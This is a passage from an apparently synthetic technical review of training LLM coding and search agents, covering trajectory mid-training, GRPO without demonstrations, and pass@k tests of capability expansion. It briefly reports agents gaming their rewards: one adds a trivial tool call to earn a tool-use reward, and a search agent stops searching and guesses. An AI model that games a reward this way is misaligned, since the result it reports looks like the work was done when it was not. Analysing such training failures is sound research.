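However, stage 3 changed both the data and the length of the training texts, and length matters a great deal for agents. ASAP allows a single observation of up to 100,000 characters, far more than the stage 2 model had processed at once. The team extended that model's context with a standard technique, but it may still have handled long runs poorly. Moving from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and adding more trajectories gained only 3.35 points, but this doesn't rule out an effect of length, because the first extension may have been the one that most runs needed.

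### Rebuilding the work behind a pull request

GitHub hosts millions of pull requests, which are proposed code changes with a description. They show what a developer changed but usually omit how the developer found the right files, which commands they ran and what failed along the way. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes two ways to supply these missing steps.

For the larger dataset, the researchers rearranged pull requests into the order in which an agent would work:

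1. They started with the description of the problem, followed by the full text of the relevant files as they stood before the change.
2. They had a post-trained Qwen model summarise the change and rewrite uninformative notes such as "fix".
3. They added the edits in the order in which the developer had made them, each with its note.

This produced 68.6 billion tokens. The documents resemble runs in which an agent finds, reads and edits files, but the researchers chose the files by checking which ones the developer had changed. The documents therefore contain no fruitless searches and no command output to react to.

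The smaller dataset consists of real runs by GLM-4.6, a post-trained model, on tasks in executable copies of real projects, with up to four attempts at each task. The researchers kept about 74,000 runs, or 3.1 billion tokens. Three quarters of these had failed the tests, but the researchers wanted the model being trained to see realistic debugging, including error messages and attempts that didn't work. They repeated the successful runs three times during training.

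They then mid-trained two pretrained-only Qwen2.5 models and fine-tuned them on successful runs. The small fine-tuning set had 0.11 billion tokens, mostly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the large one had 0.7 billion tokens from GLM-4.6. All scores are for SWE-bench Verified, and the researchers had removed its projects from the pull-request data.

| Mid-training data | Fine-tuning set | 32B model | 72B model |
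|---|---|---|---|
| None | Small | 34.8% | 38.0% |
| Pull requests | Small | 39.5% | 46.4% |
| None | Large | 53.0% | 56.6% |
| Pull requests | Large | 54.1% | 58.2% |
| Pull requests and GLM-4.6 runs | Large | 56.1% | 58.5% |
| GLM-4.6 runs | None | 43.7% | 47.1% |
| Python pull requests and GLM-4.6 runs | None | 49.9% | 54.8% |

Mid-training on all the pull requests helped in every comparison with the same fine-tuning, but much less when the fine-tuning was strong. It raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score by 8.4 points when followed by fine-tuning on the small set, and by 1.6 points when followed by the large one. When mid-training used only the Python pull requests, which make up 41.9 billion of the 68.6 billion tokens, both models scored 0.1 points lower after fine-tuning on the large set than they did with no mid-training.

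The last two rows give the most direct evidence on whether the training objective or the data is the problem. These models had no fine-tuning and ran in SWE-agent, a scaffold built for post-trained models, yet the larger one solved 54.8% of the tasks. In NVIDIA's test, by contrast, five of six pretrained-only models solved nothing when they started from the task statement alone. Next-token prediction can therefore produce a capable agent if the training data includes agent trajectories. According to *daVinci-Dev*, the models could work as agents without fine-tuning only if their mid-training had included the GLM-4.6 runs.

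Trajectories worked about as well after pretraining as during it. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 56.6% when fine-tuned on the large set without mid-training, slightly better than the 54.8% it reached through mid-training alone. Both stages trained the model to predict trajectories generated by GLM-4.6, so whether the result counts as a pretrained-only model depends largely on the stage in which the developer uses them.

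The selection of runs may matter more than the stage. After mid-training on all the GLM-4.6 runs and nothing else, the same model scored 47.1%, almost 10 points less than after fine-tuning on the successful runs alone. The two training procedures differed in other ways, so the failed runs may not explain the gap. But choosing runs by their outcome adds information about success that the prediction objective lacks. This resembles the theoretical result in which a model improves by retraining on the games it won, except that here the runs came from another model.

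### The same post-training, with and without trajectories

*Youtu-LLM* (2025), a paper from Tencent, makes a comparison that avoids the problem with the length of the training texts. Its model, which has about 2 billion parameters, had already learned to handle texts of 128,000 tokens before it saw most of the trajectories. Trajectories made up about 60% of the data in its last stage of pretraining and covered code, research, mathematics and tool use. The Tencent team gave the same post-training to versions with and without this stage.

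On SWE-bench Verified, the version trained without the trajectory stage solved 12.4% of tasks, and the version trained with it solved 17.7%. Given eight attempts, they solved 26.2% and 33.4%, respectively. Scores on four other agent benchmarks rose by 1.5 to 2.8 points, but the score on BFCL, which tests function calling, fell from 59.3% to 58.0%. The improvement may not come entirely from the trajectories, since the stage also gave the model more training overall.

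The team identified edits and tests as the actions that most often decide whether a run succeeds. For a failed coding run, it kept only the record up to the first edit or test, had a model write a different action there, and added an assessment of the result. For a failed research run, it kept the record and added an analysis of what had gone wrong. In successful coding runs, it added alternative actions at every edit and test so that the model being trained wouldn't learn only one way to proceed.

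The team also found that trajectories helped more after training on long texts than before, perhaps because a model has to connect distant parts of a run to learn from it. If the same is true of the model Qin and colleagues tested, its two changes in stage 3 may have made each other more effective.

To isolate the effect of the trajectories, Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA mid-trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 100 billion tokens, once with their full mixture and once without trajectories. Most of the mixture consists of pull requests, whole code repositories and text repeated from pretraining, with smaller amounts of file histories and system logs. Both runs used texts of up to 256,000 tokens. The team then fine-tuned both versions, and a third with no mid-training, on the same 100 billion tokens.

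| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | SWE-bench Verified, average of six scaffolds | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 48.1% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| Without trajectories | 60.5% | 49.9% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| Full mixture | 63.5% | 59.8% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

Ordinary software data and long texts together added less than a point on SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, while including trajectories added three more. Across six scaffolds, the difference averaged nearly 10 points. In the Codex scaffold, the score rose from 42.1% without mid-training to 61.1% with the full mixture. The fine-tuned agents that Gu and colleagues tested depended on one set of commands, and NVIDIA's model may have avoided this because its trajectories came from more than ten scaffolds. NVIDIA didn't train a version on trajectories from a single scaffold, so the variety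 may matter less than the trajectories themselves.

More mid-training brought further gains on some tests. In a longer run that started from a version of the model already trained on long texts, the team compared no mid-training with 500 billion tokens of it, again followed by identical fine-tuning. SWE-bench Verified rose from 60.7% to 64.5%, with nearly all of the gain coming in the first 100 billion tokens. SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, rose from 55.8% to 62.8% and was still improving at the end. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, the share of attempts that failed by filling up the context fell from 4.1% to 0.6%.

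Singhal and colleagues conclude from increases in both pass@1 and pass@3 that mid-training widened the range of tasks the model could solve. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, pass@3 rose from 72.2% to 75.0%. With only three attempts per task, though, pass@3 would also rise if the model became more reliable on tasks it could already solve.

For a larger model with 120 billion parameters, the clearest gain was on DeepSWE, the benchmark of long tasks.

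| DeepSWE score of the 120B model | 33 billion tokens of fine-tuning | 100 billion tokens of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No mid-training | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| 280 billion tokens of mid-training | 12.4% | 15.7% |

Mid-training thus improved the score about as much as tripling the fine-tuning did, and doing both worked best. This suggests that on long tasks, mid-training gave the model an improvement that this much fine-tuning alone hadn't. The team didn't test whether spending the same 280 billion tokens on more fine-tuning would have worked as well.

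Each result comes from a single training run, and scores for this model typically vary by about 2 points on DeepSWE and 1 point on SWE-bench Verified and Pro. After the longer fine-tuning, the model scored higher with mid-training than without it on SWE-bench Verified (74.3% vs. 72.9%) but lower on SWE-bench Pro (51.8% vs. 53.9%). The team doesn't consider the lower Pro score a consistent effect, because it didn't appear after the shorter fine-tuning. The DeepSWE gain appeared after both fine-tuning lengths.

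### Predicting the environment's replies

NVIDIA's recipe slightly changes the training objective as well as the data, because it leaves the environment's replies out of the loss. In an early experiment where both versions got the same fine-tuning afterwards, Singhal and colleagues measured 37.8% on SWE-bench Verified with the replies excluded and 27.5% with them included. They suggest that predicting long, noisy output may use up capacity that the model needs for learning actions.

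Other developers have got good results with the unmodified objective. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to predict all the tokens in 500,000 successful runs by a larger, post-trained Qwen model. The smaller model's score rose from 50.3% to over 61% on SWE-bench Verified, and from about 31% to over 46% on SWE-bench Multilingual. They kept the software environment's replies in the hope that the model would learn how such environments behave, but they trained no version without the replies, which might have done better still. The high starting score also suggests that the model had already had some agent training, so the experiment doesn't show what trajectories do for a model that has never seen any.

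Which tokens the model is trained to predict can therefore matter a lot. But predicting only the agent's turns is imitation, and is much closer to pretraining than to reinforcement learning.

### Reasoning practice without tools

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the November report from Yandex's Alice AI team on an 80-billion-parameter model, provides evidence that careful reasoning, which ordinary text also lacks, is not the only reason trajectories help. An early version of the model had a late stage of pretraining on long solutions to hard problems, without any tool use. The team gave this version and a pretrained-only Qwen model the same fine-tuning for agentic tasks, and the Yandex model did substantially worse on most agent benchmarks. Adding tool-use data to its pretraining narrowed the gap substantially, and on some tasks the new version matched or beat the Qwen model.

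The report gives no scores for these comparisons. The initial gap could also reflect other differences between the two families, including any trajectories in the Qwen model's own pretraining. The improvement from adding tool-use data is stronger evidence because that comparison is between versions of Yandex's own model.

Yandex reports scores for the final version of this stage, which combined reasoning with tool use. When checkpoints from before and after the stage received the same fine-tuning, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.0% to 54.2%, while the score on a benchmark of customer-service conversations rose only from 69.1% to 73.8%. These figures can't show how much the tool-use data contributed, but the team also measured some parts separately. Adding about 1 billion tokens of search trajectories improved BrowseComp-Plus by about 3 points. For tasks where an agent has to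 find, create, change and delete database records, covering new kinds of business helped more than adding similar tasks for the kinds already covered.

Yandex also ran reinforcement learning on two models, one pretrained with tool-use data and one without, after giving both the same demonstrations. The model with tool-use data trained more stably and reached a higher level of performance, though again the report gives no figures. If the advantage is real, it may be because that model succeeded at least occasionally, which gave the algorithm something to learn from.

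NVIDIA's evidence on this point is weaker. Singhal and colleagues ran 20 steps of reinforcement learning on their smaller model with and without mid-training. The mid-trained version started 2 points ahead on SWE-bench Verified and finished 2.6 points ahead, but neither version improved over its starting score. The mid-trained version made formatting errors in 0.03% of attempts, compared with 0.34% for the other. The run was too short to show whether mid-training increases how much reinforcement learning can improve a model.

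### Learning from agents that had post-training

The results suggest that pretrained-only models perform poorly more because of missing data than because of the prediction objective. But most of the data that filled the gap came from post-trained models. GLM-4.6 generated the runs for daVinci-Dev, NVIDIA used trajectories from earlier teacher models, and Yandex included records from its own reinforcement learning runs. These agents had already learned to keep to a format, test their edits and continue after an error. A model trained to predict their records can learn the same habits, and so gains some of the results of post-training without undergoing it.

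If a developer moves agent trajectories from fine-tuning into mid-training, the pretrained-only model improves, so the measured gain from post-training shrinks even if the final agent is no better. The pretrained-only model's new ability still depends on post-training, because the trajectories came from another model that had already been post-trained.

Inherited habits may also explain some of the differences in score among the six models tested earlier under ASAP. The two weakest solved about 7% of tasks with SWE-agent, close to the 10% that Qin and colleagues' own model solved before training on any trajectories. The two strongest solved 34% and 38%, closer to the 31% that model reached after all its trajectory training. Other differences between the models could also produce this pattern.

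The 10% figure is probably the better guide to what predicting ordinary text can achieve, but it is imperfect. The model had already trained on instruction-following examples, and ASAP began each of the model's runs with three steps from a post-trained agent, both of which could have raised the figure. The model's short training texts may have lowered it.

It is also unclear why trajectories work so much better than pull requests and code. They might help because they record every command, result and correction, or because a post-trained agent chose the actions better than most people writing web text would have. Training on detailed recordings of human developers at work could help separate these explanations. The recordings should work nearly as well as a strong agent's runs on the same tasks if the complete record matters most, but less well if the agent's skill matters more. Training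 on successful runs by a model that had never seen a trajectory would also show how far a text predictor can get with practice that doesn't depend on an already post-trained agent.

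## Starting reinforcement learning without demonstrations

With reinforcement learning, a pretrained-only model might not have to depend on post-trained agents, since it would learn from its own attempts. But developers usually fine-tune the model on demonstrations first, a step known as a cold start. In experiments without this step, some agents stopped using their tools, while others caught up with agents that started from instruction-tuned models.

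### Why training needs some early successes

Most of these experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at each task, and each attempt earns a reward r, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the version that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use in *Internalizing the Future*, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

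Training makes a whole attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38. If all eight fail or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both a success and a failure is 1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸.

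| Success rate per attempt | Groups of eight that give a signal |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, a batch of 1,024 attempts across 128 tasks would contain about one useful group. Success rates can easily fall that low on long tasks. By the pⁿ formula, an agent that succeeds at 80% of steps completes a 30-step task in about 0.12% of attempts, and 1% of its groups are useful. If it succeeds at 90% of steps, 29% of its groups are useful. A little training beforehand can therefore determine whether reinforcement learning gets started at all.

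These figures assume that all tasks are equally hard. If difficulty varies, a model can begin with the easier tasks. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train ten pretrained-only models without demonstrations, on maths problems that each needed a single written answer. All ten improved. Mistral-7B, one of the weakest, rose from 21.2% to 75.0% on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems. But when the team trained it on harder problems, it seldom received a reward, and its answers grew longer without becoming more accurate.

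### Agents that stop using their tools

Even an agent that often succeeds may not learn to use tools, because a reward for the final answer is the same however the agent found it. Zhang, He and colleagues studied this problem in *ASTER* (February 2026). Their agent could run Python code up to 50 times while solving a maths problem. They started with Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which its developers had already post-trained to reason at length, although the paper calls it a "base model". The model solved 72.7% of the AIME 2025 problems without tools, so it had many successes to learn from.

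The team prepared this model in five ways and then ran reinforcement learning on each version.

| Preparation | Tool use during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations | Stayed minimal |
| No demonstrations, and a reward only for correct answers that involved a tool call | Rose, then often shrank to brief checks |
| ReTool demonstrations: written solutions with some calculations turned into code | Rose, then fell |
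| DemyAgent demonstrations: runs by a coding model | Settled at about four calls |
| ASTER demonstrations: 45,000 runs by GPT-OSS-20B, many of them long | Stayed high |

Only the ASTER demonstrations led to better final accuracy than starting without demonstrations. The model was already good at solving problems by reasoning alone, so training did little to push it toward a less familiar method. Requiring a tool call didn't change this much, because the model could still earn the reward by adding one trivial check at the end.

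A search agent can stop using its tools entirely. In June 2026, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues reported testing Youtu-LLM-2B on seven sets of factual questions. The model had no post-training, but its mid-training had included 200 billion tokens of agent trajectories. It averaged 23.3% after reinforcement learning alone, 38.2% after training on about 4,000 demonstrations alone, and 46.1% after the demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning. Late in the run without demonstrations, the agent stopped searching and guessed an answer in a single turn, despite the trajectories in its mid-training.

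The penalty for invalid actions may have contributed. The team subtracted 0.01 for an invalid action and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for a question, so even this small penalty can have a large effect when the attempts otherwise score the same. Suppose all five attempts at a question give wrong answers, and one of them also includes a badly formatted search. That attempt gets an advantage of −2, and the other four get +0.5 each. If those four answered without searching, training makes guessing more likely. The team didn't test whether this happened.

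Agents also give up searching when it doesn't help. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a search engine that returned random noise, and the agent learned to avoid searching. An agent that writes poor queries might learn the same thing even with a good search engine.

The loss of tool use is not always so severe. In *InfoAgent*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a web research agent from Qwen3-14B, another post-trained model. They compared reinforcement learning alone with the same training after fine-tuning on 14,000 runs by OpenAI's o3.

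| Benchmark | Accuracy, RL alone | Accuracy, demonstrations then RL | Tool calls, RL alone | Tool calls, demonstrations then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 3.0% | 10.0% | 9.7 | 33.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 15.8% | 18.7% | 8.2 | 20.4 |
| Xbench-DS | 33.3% | 35.3% | 6.8 | 16.5 |

Without demonstrations, the agent learned to call its tools more often, but it also repeated the same queries more often. The demonstrations made a large difference on BrowseComp, whose questions require very hard-to-find facts, and only a small difference on the other two benchmarks.

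This comparison probably favours the agent with demonstrations. The team kept only training problems that the fine-tuned model solved in one to three of four attempts, which are close to ideal for training that model with GRPO. The original model would have solved fewer of them and so had fewer useful groups. A fairer test would choose problems of suitable difficulty for each model.

### Why short demonstrations did not help

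Most of the ReTool and DemyAgent demonstrations contain only one or two tool calls, and fewer than 2% contain more than ten. A model that imitates them learns to do most of its reasoning first and use code for a quick check. Reinforcement learning then has few long interactions to reinforce.

To test the effect of length, ASTER divided its demonstrations by the number of tool calls. The 4,000 runs with at least nine calls led to the best final accuracy on AIME 2025, followed by the full set of 45,000, the 37,000 runs with at most five calls, and the 22,000 with at most one. Models that started from the long runs also produced more varied text throughout training, which matters because GRPO learns from differences between attempts.

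The smallest set may also have had an advantage because less imitation left the model freer to explore. If the team trained on each set six times, as in its standard recipe, the 4,000 long runs took about 190 training steps and the 22,000 shortest runs took about 1,030. But the full set took the most steps and still came second, so the number of steps can't explain the whole ranking.

Evidence from maths suggests that too much imitation can do harm. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained-only Mistral-Small-24B on short worked solutions before reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy at first, but left it less accurate after reinforcement learning than it would have been without fine-tuning, and 500 steps lowered its final accuracy more than 100 did. The fine-tuned models also checked their work and tried alternatives less often. In both studies, short demonstrations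 seem to have taught a way of working that later training couldn't fully undo.

Long demonstrations have drawbacks too. The InfoAgent paper compared two fine-tuned models before any reinforcement learning, one trained on runs with at least ten tool calls and the other on shorter runs. The model trained on longer runs scored 7.1% on BrowseComp, while the other scored 2.8%. But it also averaged 37 tool calls per question and filled its context on 80% of questions. The paper recommends mixing in a few short runs.

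### Multi-turn training from pretrained-only models

Two other projects started from pretrained-only Qwen2.5 models, and their agents kept using tools. In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems with Python over several turns. Their first attempt, plain multi-turn training, reached 20.8% on AIME 2024, slightly worse than the 22.1% from reinforcement learning without tools.

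They traced the failure to the tool's output, which looks unlike most pretraining text. After receiving it, the model generated less probable tokens, which became part of the context for the next turn. The problem grew until the model produced a "void turn", a turn with neither a complete piece of code nor a final answer.

Void turns disrupted training in two ways. First, improbable tokens cause large updates. In the team's analysis, the size of the update for a chosen token c is proportional to

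√(1 − 2P(c) + Σ P(j)²),

where P is the model's probability for a token and the sum covers all possible tokens. If the model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, choosing the unlikely one makes this factor 99 times as large. Second, GRPO gives the whole attempt a single advantage. If an agent makes three good tool calls and then writes nonsense, training discourages the good calls as well, so the model drifts towards answering in one turn.

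The team then left every attempt with a void turn out of the update, which raised the score on AIME 2024 to 50.5%. Other projects had reached 30.0% and 40.2% starting from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of the same size. A 32-billion-parameter model that started from pretraining alone reached 59.9%, compared with 67.0% for ReTool, which used both an instruction-tuned model and demonstrations. On AIME 2025, the two scored 49.2% and 49.3%. These comparisons are rough because the projects used different data and training methods.

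The 7-billion-parameter model also had enough early success to learn from. Before any training, with Python available, it solved only 1.7% of the AIME 2024 problems but 18.0% of MATH-500, which is closer in difficulty to some of its training problems. At a success rate of 18%, about 80% of groups of eight attempts would contain both a success and a failure.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained-only and instruction-tuned models that were given the same training. The search agents answered questions from the same seven datasets that Youtu-LLM-2B's developers later used. The pretrained-only model with 7 billion parameters wrote less filler over the first 100 training steps, then searched increasingly often as its reward rose. Instruction-tuned models learned faster, but both types reached similar final training rewards.

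In the follow-up study, Jin, Yoon and colleagues added a larger model and a format reward. An agent received partial credit for a wrong answer if it had used the search format correctly, and lost some credit for a correct answer in the wrong format. The table gives average accuracy for GRPO and for PPO, which uses a second network to estimate the baseline.

| Model size and algorithm | Pretrained-only, answer reward | Instruction-tuned, answer reward | Pretrained-only, with format reward | Instruction-tuned, with format reward |
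|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 30.3% | 32.5% | 38.9% | 33.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 31.2% | 33.6% | 38.2% | 31.9% |
| 7B, PPO | 43.1% | 38.5% | 43.4% | 37.0% |
| 7B, GRPO | 35.0% | 39.6% | 42.0% | 37.8% |
| 14B, PPO | 47.9% | 43.3% | 45.9% | 45.6% |
| 14B, GRPO | 46.2% | 44.6% | 49.1% | 47.1% |

With a reward for the answer alone, each kind of start scored higher in three of the six comparisons. With the format reward, the pretrained-only start scored higher in all six, though one difference was only 0.3 points.

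Qwen2.5 is an unusually favourable starting point. Zeng and colleagues point out that its developers used a lot of synthetic data in pretraining, and that its pretrained-only models already follow instructions and check their own reasoning. The results don't show that a model trained only on ordinary web text would catch up in the same way.

### Format, habit or skill

Demonstrations can teach the format of a tool call, but results with the format reward suggest they aren't necessary for this. The partial credit also helps when early successes are rare, since a group of wrong answers can still give a training signal if some follow the format. But the reward has to be lenient. When Zeng and colleagues gave −1 to any maths answer that wasn't in a required box, even a correct one, Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed.

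The best-supported benefit of demonstrations is that they get a model into the habit of long interactions. After fine-tuning on long demonstrations, the ASTER model's score on AIME 2025 fell from 72.7% to 54.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 85.0%. Although the demonstrations lowered the score at first, they got the model to use tools persistently, and reinforcement learning could then make that way of working effective.

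Such habits can also develop without demonstrations. Xue and colleagues found that their 32-billion-parameter model corrected an error in 38.0% of its correct solutions, compared with 25.8% for ReTool. In SimpleRL-Zoo, the share of Mistral-Small-24B's answers that checked or revised earlier work rose from almost zero to about half. But neither model had to work through a long software task, where early successes would be much rarer.

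There is less evidence that a small set of demonstrations teaches new skills. *Internalizing the Future* tried to teach Youtu-LLM-2B to predict the results of its plan before each search. After fine-tuning, the model used the required format 99.86% of the time, but its predictions were often vague or wrong. Its average score was 37.4%, compared with 38.2% after fine-tuning on ordinary demonstrations. With such predictions also in the mid-training data, the same fine-tuning gave 41.8%.

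InfoAgent may be an exception. The paper argues that current models lack skills needed for web research, such as planning and backtracking, and its agent learned to vary its queries after seeing demonstrations. But the agent also made more than three times as many calls on BrowseComp, so the experiment can't show whether it searched better or just more persistently.

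## Whether reinforcement learning lets a search agent solve new questions

Reinforcement learning can raise a search agent's score by enabling it to answer new questions, or by making it more reliable on questions it already answered correctly some of the time. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these by giving an agent 64 attempts at each question before and after training. They concluded that training had expanded what the agent could do, but their evidence is weak.

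The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was already instruction-tuned, although the paper calls it the base model. The results therefore don't apply directly to pretrained-only models.

### Limiting both attempts and searches

Pass@k depends only on the number of attempts, but an agent can also be limited in how often it may act within each one. Zhai and colleagues define pass@(k,T) as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T interactions with the environment, which are searches in their experiments. They estimate it with the same formula as pass@k. When T = 0, the agent can't search, and the measure reduces to ordinary pass@k. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) later used the same measure on other kinds of tasks in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*

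Suppose a question asks for the nationality of a film's director. One page names the director, and the director's own page gives the nationality. The agent has to read the first page to know whom to look up next. If it is allowed only one search per attempt, it can learn the name but can't look it up, and more attempts don't help because each one starts without the name.

But they can make up for it by luck. If the agent guesses the nationality correctly 5% of the time, it has a 96% chance of being right at least once in 64 attempts.

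### Three kinds of questions and two kinds of training

The team used three sets of 100 test questions:

- **Maths:** problems from MATH-500, without tools. Neither kind of training included maths, so this set served as a control.
- **Independent searches:** questions that compare two things, such as which of two people was born first. The agent can look up each person without knowing anything about the other.
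- **Dependent searches:** questions like the one about the film director, where the agent needs the result of one search to write the next.

Both sets of search questions came from *HotpotQA* (2018), a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two with the evidence and eight distractors. A search returned the paragraph that best matched the query's words. An answer had to match the official one exactly, apart from details such as capital letters and articles like "the".

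The team trained two versions of the model on the same 200 HotpotQA questions, 100 of each kind. The fine-tuned version learned to imitate one scripted demonstration per question. The RL version learned from its own attempts using GRPO, in groups of eight, and earned a reward only for correct answers. The original model and both trained versions then made 64 attempts at every test question.

The table shows how many questions each model solved at least once, with up to five searches per attempt on the search questions.

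| Questions | Starting model | Fine-tuned | RL | Solved by RL but not the starting model | Solved by the starting model but not RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Dependent searches | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On dependent searches, the RL model scored slightly lower than the starting model on a single attempt, at 33.5% against 36.3%. It caught up at around four attempts and was four points ahead at 64. Yue and colleagues found the opposite in maths, where untuned models caught up as the number of attempts grew. Zhai and colleagues argue that if reinforcement learning had only made the agent more reliable, its lead should have been largest on the first attempt.

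Another possible explanation is that the RL model's attempts were more varied. Its 64 attempts at a question contained 45.5 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40.1 for the starting model. More variety can make each attempt less likely to succeed while making it more likely that at least one does. Sampling the starting model at a higher temperature might have had the same effect, but the team used a single temperature throughout and lists testing others among its most urgent next steps.

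### Five gained and one lost

If reinforcement learning had made no difference, a question that only one of the two models solved would be equally likely to favour either. Six such questions would then split at least as unevenly as five to one with probability

2 × (6 + 1) / 2⁶ ≈ 0.22.

Under a two-sided sign test, chance would produce a result like this more than one time in five, so it is weak evidence of a new ability.

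The maths control shows how easily a model can appear to gain or lose the ability to solve a problem. The RL model, which had no training in maths, started solving three problems and stopped solving three others. The model fine-tuned on search demonstrations started solving five and stopped solving none, which gives a p-value of about 0.06 on a sign test. The same test gives weaker evidence that reinforcement learning taught the model to answer dependent questions than that search demonstrations taught it maths.

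Rare successes could produce such changes without any difference in ability. A model that solves a question 1% of the time will miss it in all 64 attempts about 53% of the time, since 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53. If both models had this success rate on 12 questions, each would on average solve three that the other missed in all 64 attempts, as in the maths control.

The results on independent searches strengthen the case that reinforcement learning helped with searching in general. Across the independent and dependent sets together, the RL model gained ten questions and lost two (sign test, p ≈ 0.04). The paper describes the expansion as small for independent searches and substantial for dependent ones, but the RL model gained five questions and lost one in each set.

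As a further check, the team drew a new set of 64 attempts for each search limit. The table shows how many of the 100 dependent questions each model solved.

| Searches allowed | Starting model | Fine-tuned | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 20 | 9 |
| 1 | 67 | 54 | 71 |
| 2 | 76 | 72 | 80 |
| 3 | 76 | 75 | 78 |
| 5 | 77 | 73 | 81 |

The RL model beat the starting model under every search limit, so its lead probably isn't just luck in sampling the attempts. However, it was already four questions ahead with one search, when neither model could use one result to write the next query. Raising the limit from one search to five let each model solve ten more questions. The lead therefore doesn't seem to come from being better at chaining searches.

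A second training run might not have produced the same lead. After 850 of the 1,000 training steps, the RL model solved 78 dependent questions, only one more than the starting model. Another run, which added a small reward for retrieving unusual sets of paragraphs, ended early at step 700. That model also solved 78, including four that the starting model had missed, but it failed three that the starting model had solved.

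Zhai and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by simulating new sets of 64 attempts from each question's observed success rate. But a question with no observed successes has a rate of zero in every simulation. This treats questions the starting model hadn't solved as impossible for it, when the study was meant to find out whether they were. Even so, the interval for the number of questions gained runs from 2 to 8 for dependent searches and from 1 to 6 for maths, where no gain was expected.

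### Unsolved in 64 attempts or impossible

Zhai and colleagues formally define capability expansion as solving at least one question that the starting model could not solve with any number of attempts. Sampling a finite number of attempts cannot by itself prove that the starting model would never solve a question.

Taken literally, the definition may also be impossible to meet, because a language model normally gives every token some probability. Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. The paper's explanation of its result has a similar problem, because it describes reinforcement learning as shifting probability among strategies that the starting model already had, and a model with a successful strategy could have solved the question eventually.

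A more useful question is whether a model succeeds often enough to find a solution in a realistic number of attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows why 64 attempts may not answer even that question. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit, wrapping from nine to zero. In that order, the operations turn 52814 into 28145 and then 58145. All three models could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined two to four operations, even with 64 attempts at each.

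All three models scored zero on the test problems before reinforcement learning. After the same training, two of them still solved nothing, while Gemma-3-1B solved 47.6% of the problems on a single attempt, averaged over three runs. Gemma may have improved because, according to the training logs, it could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which gave the algorithm a few successes to reinforce.

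*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), makes a stronger case that reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time. They then used reinforcement learning on problems whose ordinary solutions were often too long for the model's output limit. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 9 of 80 test problems in 64 attempts, 11 in 256 and 14 in 1,024. It could therefore already solve five of the problems it had failed in 64 attempts, but only rarely.

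The starting model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts at each. With no success in 32,768 attempts, its average success rate on them was probably below 0.01%. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. Because the researchers knew every rule, they could see that it had learned to combine several rules into one valid step, which made its solutions short enough. The starting model might have found these solutions after millions of attempts, but for practical purposes the trained model had a new ability.

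More attempts have a drawback, though, because they also give a model more chances to guess. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, suggest also reporting the share of questions that a model solves at least some fraction τ of the time. If G(τ) is that share, then

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ G(τ) dτ.

At k = 64, about 96% of the weight falls on values of τ below 5%. Pass@64 therefore mostly measures whether a model ever succeeds, and is a poor measure of whether it does so regularly. On a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, an instruction-tuned model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. Zhai and colleagues could use the same 64 attempts to report how many questions each model solved at least, say, 20% of the time, which would be much less sensitive to one lucky answer.

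Other studies of agents with tools disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new questions. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) reports that it raised both average accuracy and pass@k by over 10% on competition maths. *rStar2-Agent* (2025), which describes a 14-billion-parameter model that solves maths problems with code, reports little further gain once the model had reached what seemed to be its limit. Its developers suspected that their training couldn't reliably extend reasoning beyond what the model had acquired in pretraining.

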